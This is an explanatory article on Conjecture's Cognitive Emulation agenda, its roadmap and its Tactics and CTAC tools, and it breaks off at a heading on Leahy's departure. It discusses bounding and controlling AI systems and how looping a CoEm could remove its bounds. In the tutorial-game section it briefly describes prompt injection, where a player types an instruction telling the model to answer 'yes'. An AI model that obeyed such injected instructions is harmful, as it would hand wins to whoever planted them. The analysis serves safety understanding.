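# Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation agenda and its products in 2024 and 2025

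## The February 2023 proposal: bounded systems that reason like people

Cognitive Emulation, or CoEm, is a plan for building artificial intelligence out of understandable parts that reproduce the steps of human reasoning. The London company Conjecture proposed it as a safer alternative to the usual method of training ever larger neural networks whose inner workings nobody understands well. The founding document is Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a short post published on 25 February and subtitled "A Naive AI Safety Proposal". A system built this way is called "a CoEm".

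Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in March 2022. Leahy and Black had earlier co-founded EleutherAI, an open-source community that trained large language models (LLMs, neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce it). According to Conjecture's *Our Story*, EleutherAI's GPT-J and GPT-NeoX were the largest open-source LLMs when they were released. Conjecture was for-profit from the start. In its founding announcement, Conjecture (2022) argued that products and private investors would let it grow quickly and offer its researchers years of security, while the founders kept complete control. Its venture backers included Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Sam Bankman-Fried. Conjecture raised roughly $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors, and grew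 from three founders and five employees to a staff of at least 22 by mid-2023.

The company's stated purpose was alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do reliably what people want. It began with several lines of research, including interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network) and theories of how LLMs behave. In a retrospective eight months in, Conjecture (2022) judged that most of its efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment and that its main interpretability result had negligible practical value. Because money was limited, it decided to concentrate on one unifying agenda. It had also started a product team, and thought in hindsight that it should have turned to products and venture capital sooner. The CoEm post followed three months later; LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)* lists it under Leahy and Alfour. The company needed both a research direction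 and something to sell, but the post is entirely about safety.

### Bounds before alignment

The goal, in the post's words, was "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Leahy gave a crude example of the difference between bounded and aligned systems in *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), an interview with Spencer Greenberg on the Clearer Thinking podcast. He said that an aligned system asked to shoot you in the foot would refuse and bring you flowers, while a CoEm would take off the whole leg. Leahy said that he did not know how to build an aligned system, or even where to start.

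A bounded system is one whose builders can predict what it is able to do before anyone uses it, and can keep it within those limits. Conjecture thought boundedness was far simpler than alignment and a useful step towards it. The company later explained the idea by comparison with the Wright brothers, who worked on a glider that could land safely before they worried about a powerful motor. In this comparison, LLMs were the engines and CoEm was the plan for the aircraft.

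### The five elements

A CoEm copies the logic of human thought without simulating neurons. If a person solves a problem by splitting it up, recalling the relevant facts and checking each inference, the program should go through the same steps. Either a neural network or ordinary code can carry out each step. Conjecture set two conditions for each component. Its outputs and effects must match what a human mind would logically do, and it must not "leak", meaning that nothing unaccounted for happens in the background unless the designers have flagged it. Conjecture wanted systems "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess", so a program that won by judging positions in a way no grandmaster could follow would not meet the standard.

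Conjecture used the word Magic, with a capital letter, for computation that works although nobody knows why or how. The term covers most modern machine learning and much human intuition. In Conjecture's view, developers usually gain new capabilities by adding more Magic. They put more computing power into a black box, which develops internal algorithms that they cannot read. The company objected most to end-to-end systems, in which one trained network does the whole task with no separately designed steps. It expected many useful functions to need some Magic, but it wanted as few such parts as possible and a clear record of where each one sits and why the system needs it.

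The model for this record was Rust, a programming language that by default protects programmers from unsafe access to memory. Programmers who need to bypass that protection mark the code with the keyword "unsafe", so anyone who later hunts for a memory error knows where to look. The comparison is good but generous, because Rust has a compiler that rejects unmarked code when it breaks the rules, and Conjecture named no tool that would do the same for a system containing neural networks. A label on a Magical part also marks only where the guarantee stops, not how much can go wrong past that point.

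Conjecture wanted developers to understand a system's components so that they could predict what it would be able to do. Builders of ordinary LLMs have power laws, which relate a model's size and training to its average error, but Conjecture argued that these can't be used to predict which capabilities will emerge. Its example was GPT-3, the LLM that OpenAI released in 2020. People discovered many of its abilities long after release, and were still finding new uses and unexplained failures in models of this kind when the post appeared. A developer in that position cannot tell when a harmless system has become dangerous. Conjecture called it a core hope that engineers who understood a system's components could work out its limits in advance and keep it to a roughly human level. This requires inferring the limits of the whole from the limits of the parts, and Conjecture gave no argument that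 this inference is sound, although organisations of ordinary people regularly build things that no member could build alone.

Conjecture aimed for human-level abilities because people have long experience of making institutions work when every participant has such abilities. It did not think humans were inherently aligned, or likely to stay sane under extreme and unfamiliar conditions, but we know roughly where human thinking works acceptably and how bad the failures get. Laws and regulations are written for participants with human limits, and Conjecture expected them to fail for an AGI without those limits. It therefore proposed a test. If a scheme that involves humans breaks, or behaves very differently, when CoEms replace the humans, the developer has built "just slightly fancier unaligned AGI". For instance, if a firm requires two clerks to approve every large payment, a CoEm that replaces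 one of them should make a clerk's mistakes, and should not find a way around the rule that no clerk would think of.

The last element is corrigibility, meaning that a system lets people correct it and change its task. Conjecture observed that humans are "sorta, kinda, sometimes" corrigible. For example, workers do many kinds of jobs for pay, and speedrunners, who compete to finish video games in the shortest time, put enormous effort into lowering an arbitrary number. Conjecture expected the same flexibility to come fairly naturally with human-like cognition, and expected to be able to leave out most of the rest of human psychology, such as emotions, values and desires.

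This fits poorly with the swap test. Conjecture granted in a footnote that law and social institutions assume that emotion, culture and self-preservation constrain people, as well as limited ability. The clerk in the example above obeys the payment rule partly from fear of dismissal or prison, and perhaps from loyalty. A CoEm without desires has no such fear. It may also have no motive to steal, which could well make up for the missing constraints, but then it is safe for a different reason than the clerk, and Conjecture had asked for systems as safe as humans "for the same reasons".

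### A trace that the user can check

The post gives little detail about how any of this would look to a user. Leahy gave more four months later, when he spoke to Clearer Thinking. He first described a CoEm as a system as smart as humans and no smarter. Greenberg objected that even Deep Blue, IBM's old chess computer, was superhuman at chess, and that ChatGPT has read more than any person could. Leahy accepted this and instead described a CoEm as a system that solves problems the way humans do. It might well outperform people, partly because it does not sleep.

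Leahy then asked listeners to imagine someone who cannot program asking an AI for software. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, returns code that this person cannot judge. It will explain the code on request, but nothing ties the explanation to the process that produced the code, and a second request may bring a completely different explanation. A finished CoEm would return the code with a causal trace, a record of which thoughts occurred, which evidence each decision used and how they led to the result. The user could ask for the reasons behind any step, and then for the reasons behind those. He stressed that such a CoEm was hypothetical, and that it would be a software system with neural networks among its parts, not one large network trained on data from humans.

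Leahy thought this was possible because human science already works this way. No one person understands a whole laptop, yet an unbroken chain of human explanations runs from transistor physics to the operating system. The thousands of people who built the laptop had to coordinate through language, which conveys little information at a time, and people can keep only about seven items in short-term memory. The ideas they share must therefore be fairly simple, or they could neither teach them nor build on them. Leahy concluded that a system can reach the level of human science without leaps that no human could follow.

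Greenberg replied that scientists often reach an idea through intuition they cannot explain and work out the explicit argument afterwards, when they defend the result to others. Leahy largely agreed. He said that fast intuitive thinking is horribly complicated and that reproducing it cleanly might take 50 years of research, but that LLMs already capture most of what a CoEm would need from it. He thought people overestimate how much of science depends on flashes of genius, since most of the work happens on paper, between people and in institutions.

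This exchange describes the design more concretely than the post does. An LLM supplies the intuition, and explicit steps around it supply the reasoning that people can inspect. The design still contains a good deal of Magic. The laptop example shows that people can produce a checkable chain of explanations for something they have built, but an argument about human science cannot establish whether an LLM confined to small steps will stay within the role its designers gave it.

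### The contrast with uploaded brains

A CoEm is easily confused with an "em", the term the economist Robin Hanson uses for a simulation of a physical human brain. Some writers on AI risk, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, have regarded such uploads as a comparatively safe route to AGI. Conjecture replied that the two would be safe for different reasons. Trust in an upload depends on the copying process, because a faithful copy will act as the original person would. But the upload remains a black box, and nobody can confirm by reading it that the copying went well. Trust in a CoEm rests on the finished artifact, which people should be able to examine directly.

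Leahy described a CoEm to Clearer Thinking as something like an extension of the user's brain, with no personality or emotions. The system reasons toward goals the user chooses and pursues none of its own, so it is not an agent.

### Ending the period of acute risk

Conjecture planned to build CoEms as powerful systems within the human range and use them to work on the problems that stand in the way of a better form of safe AI. It especially wanted better methods of finding out what is true and formal alignment solutions that would hold even for a superintelligence. It did not see CoEms as the final form of safe AI, or as systems that people could leave unsupervised to look after humanity's interests. Conjecture considered this plan a promising way to end the acute risk period (the time when someone could deploy an uncontrolled AGI) before the first AGI arrived.

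*A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* quotes an interview in which Leahy also said he would use CoEms to produce "massive amounts of economic value" and trade with everybody, giving people whatever they wanted in return for not building AGI. He said this assumed that nobody stole the systems first.

Leahy told Clearer Thinking that a CoEm should let one person work like 1,001 human-level minds, not make that person a thousand times smarter. It should also be unable to invent any technology that the mathematician John von Neumann could not have invented. But earlier in the conversation, he had guessed that a thousand sociopaths with von Neumann's mind would be enough to destroy the world, or at least to start a world war. So by his own account, limiting a system to human-level ability does not make it safe. Safety has to come from the system having no goals and the user being careful,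 and Leahy thought both were easy to undo. A CoEm would lose its bounds if someone ran it in a loop, so that it kept prompting itself as the experimental program AutoGPT did with GPT-4, and told it to build nanotechnology. He also expected that removing the safeguards would often make a system stronger.

### Concessions and withheld details

In the post, Conjecture acknowledged that CoEm was a slower path to AGI and compared it, in effect, to Deep Blue, which took a great deal of custom human work and was far weaker than AlphaZero, DeepMind's later and in some sense simpler program. The comparison weakens the case for a plan that has to deliver before less careful developers do. Leahy's answer was to slow the others down. By mid-2023 he was spending much of his time on policymakers and the press, and he wanted governments to stop the race to AGI.

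The proposal also offered no protection against misuse, so a malicious or negligent user could still cause a catastrophe with a CoEm. Conjecture claimed only that the proposal would take the world from certain disaster to a situation where disaster could be avoided. The company took no credit for the ideas. It wrote that its own contribution was largely to take existing ideas seriously and put them together. It said similar ideas had come from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, the research group Ought and, to a certain degree, the alignment researchers John Wentworth and Paul Christiano and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

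Conjecture kept the technical details to itself because most other developers were racing to build AI as powerful and general as possible. Non-disclosure had been its default since it announced itself in April 2022, and by November a policy on hazardous information covered every employee. Leahy defended the practice to Clearer Thinking, arguing that a system of this type would need the security of a nation state and that published papers would help others rebuild it without the limits. The reasoning is consistent, but the secrecy left outsiders with a list of properties that a CoEm should have and no method for obtaining them. Readers of Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* were soon asking for a concrete research path.

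## How the agenda was restated in 2024 as a way to build reliable software

Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a web page dated July, presented CoEm as something that would fit into personal and business workflows, and compared two ways of building AI.

On the risky "default" path, a developer trains a superintelligent model as the core "brain" and fine-tunes it to be as general and powerful as possible. The developer then adds agents, programs that let the model act on its own, and gives the system tools and an unbounded environment. On the CoEm path, the developer trains LLMs for specific, predictable tasks and assembles the system from components, using as few LLMs as possible. The first systems would automate work that people already do, and developers would build up from those to harder workflows. Conjecture called the reusable pieces "macros", the usual word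 for a stored sequence of commands.

Instead of autonomous agents, Conjecture proposed a human-in-the-loop "meta-system" that could reliably build a submodule for any human-level task. Such a system would itself be very general, and Conjecture did not explain how the person in the loop would keep it bounded.

Conjecture expected that if developers built such systems well, the main danger would shift from misalignment, where a system does something nobody asked for, to misuse, where somebody asks for something harmful. The company wrote of "guarantees" about what a system would do and why. In February it had called predicting capabilities a core hope, and in July it described no method for turning that hope into a guarantee.

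### Ten simple tasks in order

In *2 Years*, Leahy (2024) announced on 15 February that Conjecture, by then 20 people, was "all in on CoEm". He wrote that most of what the company had tried had not worked. The first ideas for CoEm dated from late summer 2022. The company published it as its main safety proposal well before it was sure of the direction, which took another year of work after early 2023.

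Leahy now called the goal Control. By this he meant that people know what a system can and cannot do, and that it does exactly what they tell it, "nothing more, nothing less". The main requirement in the 2023 post had been that people know a system's limits. Control adds exact obedience, which customers also want from software.

Leahy described the method in more detail than before. Developers split a task into primitive steps and make each one reliable with fine-tuning, synthetic data (training examples that a program or model generates) and scaffolding (ordinary code that calls an LLM and handles its answers). They then combine the steps into larger tasks. For a supplier's invoice, the steps might be to read the amount, find the matching order, compare the two and draft a query if they differ. Leahy wrote that Conjecture's hybrids of LLMs and software could perform such steps "with perfect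 accuracy". He said a CoEm might write worse poetry than GPT-4, but if told to do ten simple tasks in order, it would do them in order every time. He also said that if it could do a task once, it could do it any number of times without fault.

This is demanding because, if each of *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, all of them succeed with probability only *p*ⁿ.

| Success rate per step | All 10 steps succeed | All 100 steps succeed |
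| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | about 60% | about 0.6% |
| 99% | about 90% | about 37% |
| 99.9% | about 99% | about 90% |

A developer who wants a ten-step sequence to succeed 99% of the time therefore needs each step to succeed about 99.9% of the time. Even then, a firm that runs the sequence a thousand times a day will see about ten daily failures, whereas Leahy's claim, as he worded it, requires a success rate of exactly 100%.

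In practice, failures cluster, because one badly scanned invoice may upset several steps at once. The whole sequence therefore succeeds somewhat more often than the table suggests, though never more often than its weakest step. Scaffolding can also help a lot. If ordinary code can recognise a wrong answer and run the step once more, a 95% step becomes a 99.75% step, and ten of them succeed together about 97.5% of the time. This assumes that the check is never wrong and that the second attempt is independent of the first. Such a check works for an invoice whose lines must add up to the total, but is much less useful for a step such as judging whether a customer is angry.

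Part of the claim is easy to meet, because a program that calls ten steps in sequence will call them in that order every time, whereas an LLM given all ten instructions in one prompt may skip one. But a fixed order does not make the result of each step correct. One success also says little about the next, because a business task brings new input each time. An LLM that reads one supplier's invoice correctly may still misread another's if the layout is different.

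Leahy published no error rate, test set or customer result with the claim of "perfect accuracy", and he and Alfour gave none in the company's December roadmap. The phrase is best read as a design goal, although he described it as something the company could do.

He also promoted CoEm as a commercial product, calling it "the AI businesses actually want to buy". He argued that companies want a system that carries out commands as instructed, not "a quirky brain in a jar with a personality disorder". He said Conjecture was already working with its first enterprise customers, whom he did not name, and wanted a few more that needed very high reliability.

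### Capability without understanding

On 2 December, Leahy and Alfour (2024) extended the business framing in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, which described AI as "a software problem". They wrote that people want cognitive software from AI, meaning programs that carry out instructions one could write down for an intern but cannot yet write as ordinary code. They argued that companies run on such instructions, and that developers should therefore build, test and maintain AI as good engineers do other software.

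Their central argument is that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, has separated what a system can do from how well its makers understand it. In most engineering, understanding limits what people can build. They experiment with something small, learn how it works, and then build something large and reliable. If they go too far beyond what they understand, things soon break. Software that grows too complex reaches a state Leahy and Alfour called "software senescence", in which every repair or new feature is so hard that development stalls. A developer of neural networks can keep going, because adding Magic brings new abilities without new understanding. Leahy and Alfour compared the result to a cancer because nothing in the process itself stops the growth.

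Leahy and Alfour illustrated the problem with a story from a forum user who said he had worked at Oracle. The company's main product, a database, consisted of millions of lines of code that nobody fully understood, with thousands of interacting settings. After each change, the engineers ran millions of tests, which took days, and then fixed whatever had broken. Leahy and Alfour thought AI developers were worse off. Oracle's engineers could at least test one part of the code alone, while developers of an LLM can only run evaluations on the whole network, and a change that improves one result may worsen another without warning.

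Complexity also protects people from blame. If a programmer at Facebook wrote a line of code that made posts by an ethnic minority less visible, a court could find the line and the person who wrote it. When a neural network has the same effect, the company can say that nobody intended it.

The point about the missing brake is persuasive, and it explains why Conjecture did not expect good practice to develop by itself. But the Oracle story supports Conjecture's case less than it seems to. Oracle kept selling that database at high prices, so customers evidently will pay for software that nobody fully understands if it works well enough. Leahy and Alfour were optimistic because they believed that the same methods would make AI both more useful and safer. Their own argument gives a reason for doubt, since a competitor who can add capabilities without understanding them does not have to wait until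 it does.

The roadmap has five phases:

1. Conjecture provides the servers, databases and other infrastructure through Tactics, its online platform for small programs that call LLMs.
2. It develops CTAC, a programming language designed for writing those programs, which it calls tactics.
3. Developers scale horizontally, which means that they cover more tasks of similar difficulty while keeping the growing system coherent.
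4. They scale vertically, which means that they teach the underlying model to handle harder tasks and keep track of what it learns.
5. They write programs that emulate human cognition, and so arrive at CoEm.

Conjecture called this a sketch and expected it to change. The company said it had already done a fair amount of work on the last two phases.

### Phase 3: learning stored in readable code

The model for horizontal scaling was Voyager (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), a program that uses GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 controls the player only by writing short JavaScript programs, called skills, that use a set of ready-made commands.

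Each cycle starts when GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the player's surroundings, inventory and past successes. Voyager retrieves the five most relevant skills from its library, and GPT-4 writes a new program that can call them. Voyager runs the program and returns any error messages and game feedback, such as that the player needs two more planks to make sticks. A second instance of GPT-4 checks whether the program achieved the task and, if not, suggests a correction. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager tries another task. If the program works, Voyager stores it under a short description so that later programs can reuse it.

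Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other LLM agents that Wang and colleagues tested. To see how much Voyager's library contributed, they placed the player in a new world with an empty inventory and set four unfamiliar tasks, with three attempts at each. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts and needed about 18 to 21 rounds per task. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 and needed about 26 to 36 rounds. AutoGPT failed all 12 on its own but succeeded in four with Voyager's library. There were few attempts, but AutoGPT's improvement is good evidence that Voyager's learning was in the code, where a different program could use it.

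Leahy and Alfour called such a design a "Crystalline Learning System" because what it learns crystallises into separate pieces of code instead of being stored in a neural network's weights. They imagined a general version that operated a computer with a keyboard and mouse. By default that would be quite unsafe, since nothing would limit what it might learn to do. But its skills would be ordinary programs, which people could read, measure for complexity or write themselves. Developers could then extend the system without making the underlying model a more powerful black box.

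Voyager only partly supports that last point. The player obtained 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when the older GPT-3.5 did. A readable library made a strong model more effective, but most of the ability still came from the model.

Voyager also showed how such a library goes wrong. Leahy and Alfour looked through the skills from one run and found sensible ones such as "craftChest" and "mineCoalOre", followed by narrower ones such as "catchFiveFishSafely", "mineCopperOreWithStonePickaxe" and "mineFiveCoalOresV2". A competent programmer would write one mining function and let the caller specify the ore, quantity and tool. If each combination has its own function, the library fills with near-duplicates, and a mistake fixed in one may remain in others. Wang and colleagues had instructed GPT-4 in the prompt to make its functions "generic and reusable", but this did not prevent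 the problem. Leahy and Alfour made preventing such clutter the key problem of phase 3.

Leahy and Alfour's main remedy was human review, which Wang and colleagues had deliberately left out because they meant Voyager to run without human intervention. A person can read the code before a run, watch and pause the program during it, and study the trace afterwards. For example, someone reviewing a program that processes expense claims might notice in the code that it can send payments, have it pause at any payment above a limit, and later use the trace to find out why it approved a false receipt. Leahy and Alfour wanted better tools for each of these stages. They mentioned type systems, which catch some kinds of error before a program runs, and improved versions of cyclomatic complexity, an old measure that counts the independent paths through a piece of code. Conjecture had also built tools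 in-house for looking inside a neural network while debugging a prompt, but did not consider them ready for release.

Unlike Voyager's skills, Conjecture's tactics can call an LLM while they run. A Voyager skill contains only JavaScript and game commands, so a reader can work out what it will do. If a line in a tactic uses a model to decide whether a contract looks unusual, a reader can see where the Magic is but can't tell what the model will answer. Review also takes time, and Conjecture hoped eventually to hand some of it to "properly constrained and reliable" AI reviewers. Voyager already relied on an AI judge. Without it, the number of items fell by 73%, but it sometimes made mistakes, such as failing to recognise spider string as a sign that the player had beaten a spider.

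### Phase 4: deliberate teaching and Empty Language Models

Readable code is poorly suited to some abilities. Leahy and Alfour cited automations that have to be fast, tasks that depend on style or "vibes", and facts that a model should simply know while it does something else. Developers have to change the model itself to add these abilities, usually by training it on a large amount of data and hoping that better evaluation scores mean better work.

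The two authors wanted a procedure they called deliberate teaching. A developer would add one piece of knowledge, check whether and how the model had absorbed it, see how it had affected everything else, and undo the change if the effects were unwanted. If a shop taught its model that refunds above £200 need a manager's approval, for example, the developer would test whether the model applies the rule to refunds and whether it has started to send warranty repairs to the manager.

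This is difficult with an existing LLM because nobody knows everything it has already learned, and reverse-engineering it seemed hopeless to Leahy and Alfour. They proposed a speculative solution, the Empty Language Model, which would first learn patterns but no facts. Developers would then add the facts they needed one at a time, so they would know which information had gone into the model (provenance) and which generalisations the model had drawn from it (cognitive provenance). Leahy and Alfour hoped this would allow unit tests for a model's knowledge, like the small tests programmers write for single functions, and perhaps formal guarantees.

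Conjecture did not explain how to produce training data that contains patterns but no facts. The two are hard to separate, because a model that learns what a capital city is from examples will also learn some capitals.

Leahy and Alfour wrote that a true Empty Language Model was too expensive for Conjecture and invited readers to fund one. In the meantime, the company's researchers worked on fine-tuning. They wanted to teach a model a set of facts, constraints or instructions, predict how it would generalise from them, and keep it from picking up anything else, such as human psychology from the comments programmers leave in code. But fine-tuning starts with an existing model, so it leaves in place the unknown contents that Empty Language Models were supposed to remove. Leahy and Alfour called the research highly speculative, but in the same paragraph wrote that they had made significant progress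 and thought they knew "how to get all the way". They published no results from it with the roadmap and did not expect it to reach products soon.

### Phase 5: human cognition, on another day

Leahy and Alfour took their main example for the last phase from mathematics. Mathematicians have studied a few of their proof techniques in great detail, such as forcing, a method for showing that certain statements cannot be proved from the usual axioms. But they pass on many others in conversation and never write them down properly. A major milestone for CoEm would be to extract such intuitions systematically, so that programs could reuse them at scale.

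Conjecture compared this work to teaching. Experts would learn from building a CoEm, just as teachers come to understand something better by explaining it to many different people. Conjecture had earlier argued that institutions are built for human reasoning, and it now added that the present economy runs on human reasoning too.

Conjecture said little more about the mechanism, writing that the questions of what human cognition is and how to reproduce it would "have to wait for another day". The 2023 proposal had depended on answering these questions, because a program cannot follow the steps of human reasoning until somebody has specified them. Twenty-one months later, Conjecture had described a good deal of engineering to surround that specification but had not published the specification.

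### A safety proposal becomes a sales argument

The five elements of 2023 were safety restrictions, and Conjecture had acknowledged that CoEm was a slower path. By 2024 the company was promoting the same restrictions, including careful decomposition, as a commercial advantage. It now presented CoEm as a solution to unreliable business software as well as uncontrolled AGI. Conjecture had also become somewhat less secretive. It still did not disclose its fine-tuning methods, but it now described its tools and invited the public to try them.

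The meaning of CoEm also shifted during 2024. In February, Leahy used the word for what Conjecture was already building with customers. In December, it referred to the final and least developed phase, and the things people could use had other names. This made commercial sense because customers could benefit from the early phases even if nobody ever reached the last one. However, sales of early-phase software would not be evidence that Conjecture could build a system bounded in the 2023 sense.

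Leahy and Alfour were still concerned about extinction, and opened the roadmap by warning that AI was on course to replace all of humanity and that people were unlikely to survive this. They still wanted understanding to come before capability, and they repeated that good engineering would not prevent misuse or negligence.

The plan also still depended on nobody building superintelligence first. In 2023, it required CoEms to do their work before the first AGI arrived. In the 2024 roadmap, Leahy and Alfour explicitly assumed that humanity would choose not to go straight for superintelligence. Nothing in the roadmap's five phases would bring about that choice, and they referred readers to a separate text, *A Narrow Path*, for policies that might.

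## The products, from Tactics and CTAC to Leahy's departure in 2026

In early 2023, around the time of the CoEm post, Conjecture released Verbalize, an online speech-to-text service for consumers. It had no evident connection with CoEm. Two anonymous critics, one of them a technical AI safety researcher, wrote that year in *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* that Verbalize seemed easy to use but no more powerful than open-source alternatives such as OpenAI's Whisper. They knew of no detailed evaluation, and did not think that such a recent product had succeeded commercially yet. They estimated that about a third of Conjecture's staff worked on products, which would have been about seven people.

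In February 2024, Leahy wrote that Conjecture was "already starting to work" with business partners, so the projects for its first enterprise customers were probably at an early stage. Ten months later, the company introduced a platform for the public, whose tutorials were about games.

### Tactics: small programs that call a model

Tactics grew out of a problem in Conjecture's own research. Leahy and Alfour wrote that poor infrastructure had slowed the company down more than a lack of research ideas. Whenever it wanted to turn an experiment into a working application, such as a writing assistant or an internal search engine, its programmers lost a lot of time to database connections, logins and similar chores that Tactics later handled.

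The example in the roadmap is one line long:

`selected_animal = $do("give me a random fluffy mammal")`

The `$do` call sends the text in brackets to an LLM. The program waits for the answer and stores it in the variable `selected_animal`, which later lines can use. As soon as the user has written this line, the tactic has a web address, and other software can send a request there and get an animal back. Conjecture supplied the database, the login system and extra computing capacity for busy periods, and users could switch between LLM providers. Leahy and Alfour compared the platform to services such as Firebase, Google's ready-made backend for apps. The platform's main addition was built-in access to LLMs.

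*Build a Simple Game with Tactics!* (Edwards, 2024) shows how the parts fit together in a guessing game. The player has three lives and must identify animals from facts about them. One LLM call picks an animal, and another produces a fact that does not mention its name. After the player types a guess, a third call checks whether the guess and the animal are the same or very similar, with the model instructed to answer only yes or no. Ordinary code does the rest, adding a point or taking away a life and starting new rounds until no lives remain.

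Anyone who reads the code can follow this sequence and see where it is fragile. The program awards a point only if the reply is exactly "yes", so the player would lose a life if the model answered "Yes." instead. Edwards recommended a schema, a fixed format for the model's output, as a better method. The program also pastes the player's guess into the question for the model, which allows prompt injection. A player who typed an instruction to answer yes, instead of an animal, might well win the point.

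Other faults can't be found by reading the code. The default model on Tactics was Llama 3, an LLM from Meta. Edwards set it to give fairly random answers, but warned that it was still "absolutely obsessed with Kangaroos". Edwards suggested asking the model for a batch of animals, letting ordinary code choose one at random, and keeping a list of those already used. This applies CoEm's advice on a small scale, by moving a job from a model nobody understands to code that people can follow.

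The other tutorial, *Building an Infinite Craft clone with Tactics* (Alfour, 2024), recreates a game by Neal Agarwal in which players combine words to make new ones. For example, water and flame make steam. Alfour's version, Endless Alchemy, has a leaderboard, and players try to reach the word "house" in as few combinations as possible. The game uses a single prompt to ask an LLM for something "in between" the two words. When Alfour tested it with earth and wind, he got dust.

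Most of the remaining code prevents cheating. Tactics opens a session for each new visitor and stores in it the four starting elements and every word the player makes. If a player submits a word that is not stored there, the program returns an error without calling the model. This also happens to prevent prompt injection, because players can submit only words the game has already given them.

Alfour then added a cache, which saves the result of each new combination and reuses it when anyone tries that pair again. LLMs may answer the same question differently each time, which would be unfair in a competition, and each call takes time and costs money. The cache comes close to Leahy's promise that a CoEm able to do a task once could do it any number of times, but it works only for pairs that someone has already tried, and it keeps the model's first answer whether that answer was good or bad.

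The published code has some mistakes. If the second word is missing from the player's record, the error message names the first word instead. The line that should save the model's answer uses a variable called `output`, which the program never sets, when the answer is in `combined`. The cache also treats fire with water and water with fire as separate pairs, so they may give different results. A programmer can find these mistakes in a few minutes, which is good evidence for Conjecture's view that people can review software of this kind.

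### CTAC and the idea of undoing a failed step

Leahy and Alfour argued that programming language design already deals with how a person can tell a computer what to do and get what they wanted. They disagreed with people who see aligning AI with human wishes as closer to abstract philosophy than to engineering. CTAC was their attempt to design a language around LLMs, "somewhere halfway between a traditional programming language and a prompting language". The code in the tutorials, presumably CTAC, looks much like JavaScript with `$do` and a few other additions.

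Conjecture made CTAC a new language instead of the more usual library, a collection of functions for an existing language. Leahy and Alfour thought a library would inherit decades of accumulated complexity from that language and its tools. They also wanted new kinds of control flow, the rules that determine which step runs next, and these are hard to add from inside a language someone else controls. Conjecture controlled CTAC's interpreter, the program that runs its code, so it could change the rules directly. It also expected to discover new basic operations for LLM programs and wanted to try them quickly.

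These are reasonable arguments for a research tool, but a customer's programmers have to learn a new language, give up most of their existing tools, and depend on one small company for both the interpreter and the servers.

Ltac, a language for writing proofs in Coq, inspired CTAC and the word "tactics". Coq, since renamed Rocq, is a proof assistant, a program that checks a mathematical proof as its author builds it. It keeps a list of goals, the statements the author still has to prove. A tactic in Ltac replaces a goal with simpler ones, proves it outright, or fails.

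As an example, Leahy and Alfour wrote that the keyword `try` runs a tactic, restores the earlier state of the proof if the tactic fails, and then tries again. The last part is wrong. According to the Rocq manual, `try` catches the error and leaves the goal unchanged, but does not run the tactic again. The keyword for repetition is `repeat`, which applies a tactic until it fails or makes no further change. One example in the manual starts from the false statement that 1 = 0 and 2 = 0 and 3 = 0. The tactic `split` divides a statement at an "and", so `repeat split` produces three goals, one for each equation. It then stops because `split` fails on a single equation.

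The slip doesn't change why `try` is admirable. In most languages, a programmer who wants to undo a failed step has to save and restore everything the step might have changed. If a program updated a customer's address in three databases and failed at the third, an equivalent of `try` could restore the other two with one word.

This idea is harder to apply to LLMs than Leahy and Alfour suggested. Coq rejects an invalid step, so a failure is always clearly signaled. An LLM that misreads the customer's address returns a wrong address without an error, and the program continues. Proof steps also change only the proof, whereas a business program may already have sent an email or paid somebody by the time it fails.

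Leahy and Alfour wanted CTAC to have several other operations of this kind. One would apply a tactic to every file in a folder, or to twenty websites, and combine the results by meaning. Another would choose the most relevant tactic for a situation. A third would examine a program's recent trace and pause for a person if something looked wrong.

They also proposed two keywords that would have an LLM work with the trace. With `reflect`, the model would write down its thoughts about the program's recent steps. With `reify`, it would turn those steps into a new tactic. If someone had sorted twenty complaints with a model's help, `reify` might produce a program that sorts the next twenty the same way. It could also fill a library with near-duplicates like those Voyager produced. Leahy had complained in 2023 that nothing ties an LLM's explanation of its work to the process that produced the work.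 A real trace would give the model better material for `reflect`, but the model's comments would still need checking.

In December 2024, much of this was still only planned. Leahy and Alfour called CTAC "far, far from feature complete" and an early proof of concept. Alfour said Tactics was in alpha, an early stage of testing, and called its documentation "a bit iffy". He invited people to become testers and hear about its undocumented features.

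| Feature | Status in December 2024 |
| --- | --- |
| LLM calls with `$do`, a web address for every tactic, database, sessions and login | Working on Tactics, in alpha |
| CTAC | Open for anyone to try as an early proof of concept |
| Tools for looking inside a neural network while debugging a prompt | Built at Conjecture but not released |
| Choosing a tactic by relevance, pausing when a trace looks wrong | Wanted for CTAC |
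| `reflect`, `reify` and built-in tracking of uncertainty | Proposed |

### How much of CoEm was in the tools

The `$do` call partly serves the purpose that Conjecture had admired in Rust's "unsafe" keyword. In both tutorials, every use of an LLM goes through it, so a reader can find the Magic in a program by searching for `$do`. But the model behind the call is the kind of end-to-end system that Conjecture had objected to in 2023. In February 2024, Leahy had described specially fine-tuned models that performed basic steps perfectly. The tutorials instead used Llama 3 as Meta had trained it. Enterprise customers may have received something better, but Conjecture published no description of it.

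Tactics could limit what a model was able to affect. The worst Llama 3 can do in Edwards's game is misjudge a guess or print something unsuitable, because the code gives it no other way to act. This is a real safety property that an autonomous agent with free use of a computer lacks. However, it comes from the decision to write a small program, so a Python script that calls an LLM for the same purpose would have it too. A tactic that carried out whatever the model proposed would be just as readable but would hardly limit the model.

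The 2023 proposal also required each component to reach its result as a person would. Tactics left that entirely to its users. A programmer could split a judgement into the steps a careful person would take, or have the model make the whole judgement in one call, as Edwards did to check whether two animals in the game were similar enough.

Small calls have a practical advantage because a developer can test each one separately. Edwards could have given the model 500 pairs of guesses and answers, counted its mistakes, and decided whether to rewrite the prompt. A count like this would have been the natural way to support the claim of "perfect accuracy", but neither tutorial included one.

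### The search for partners and Leahy's departure
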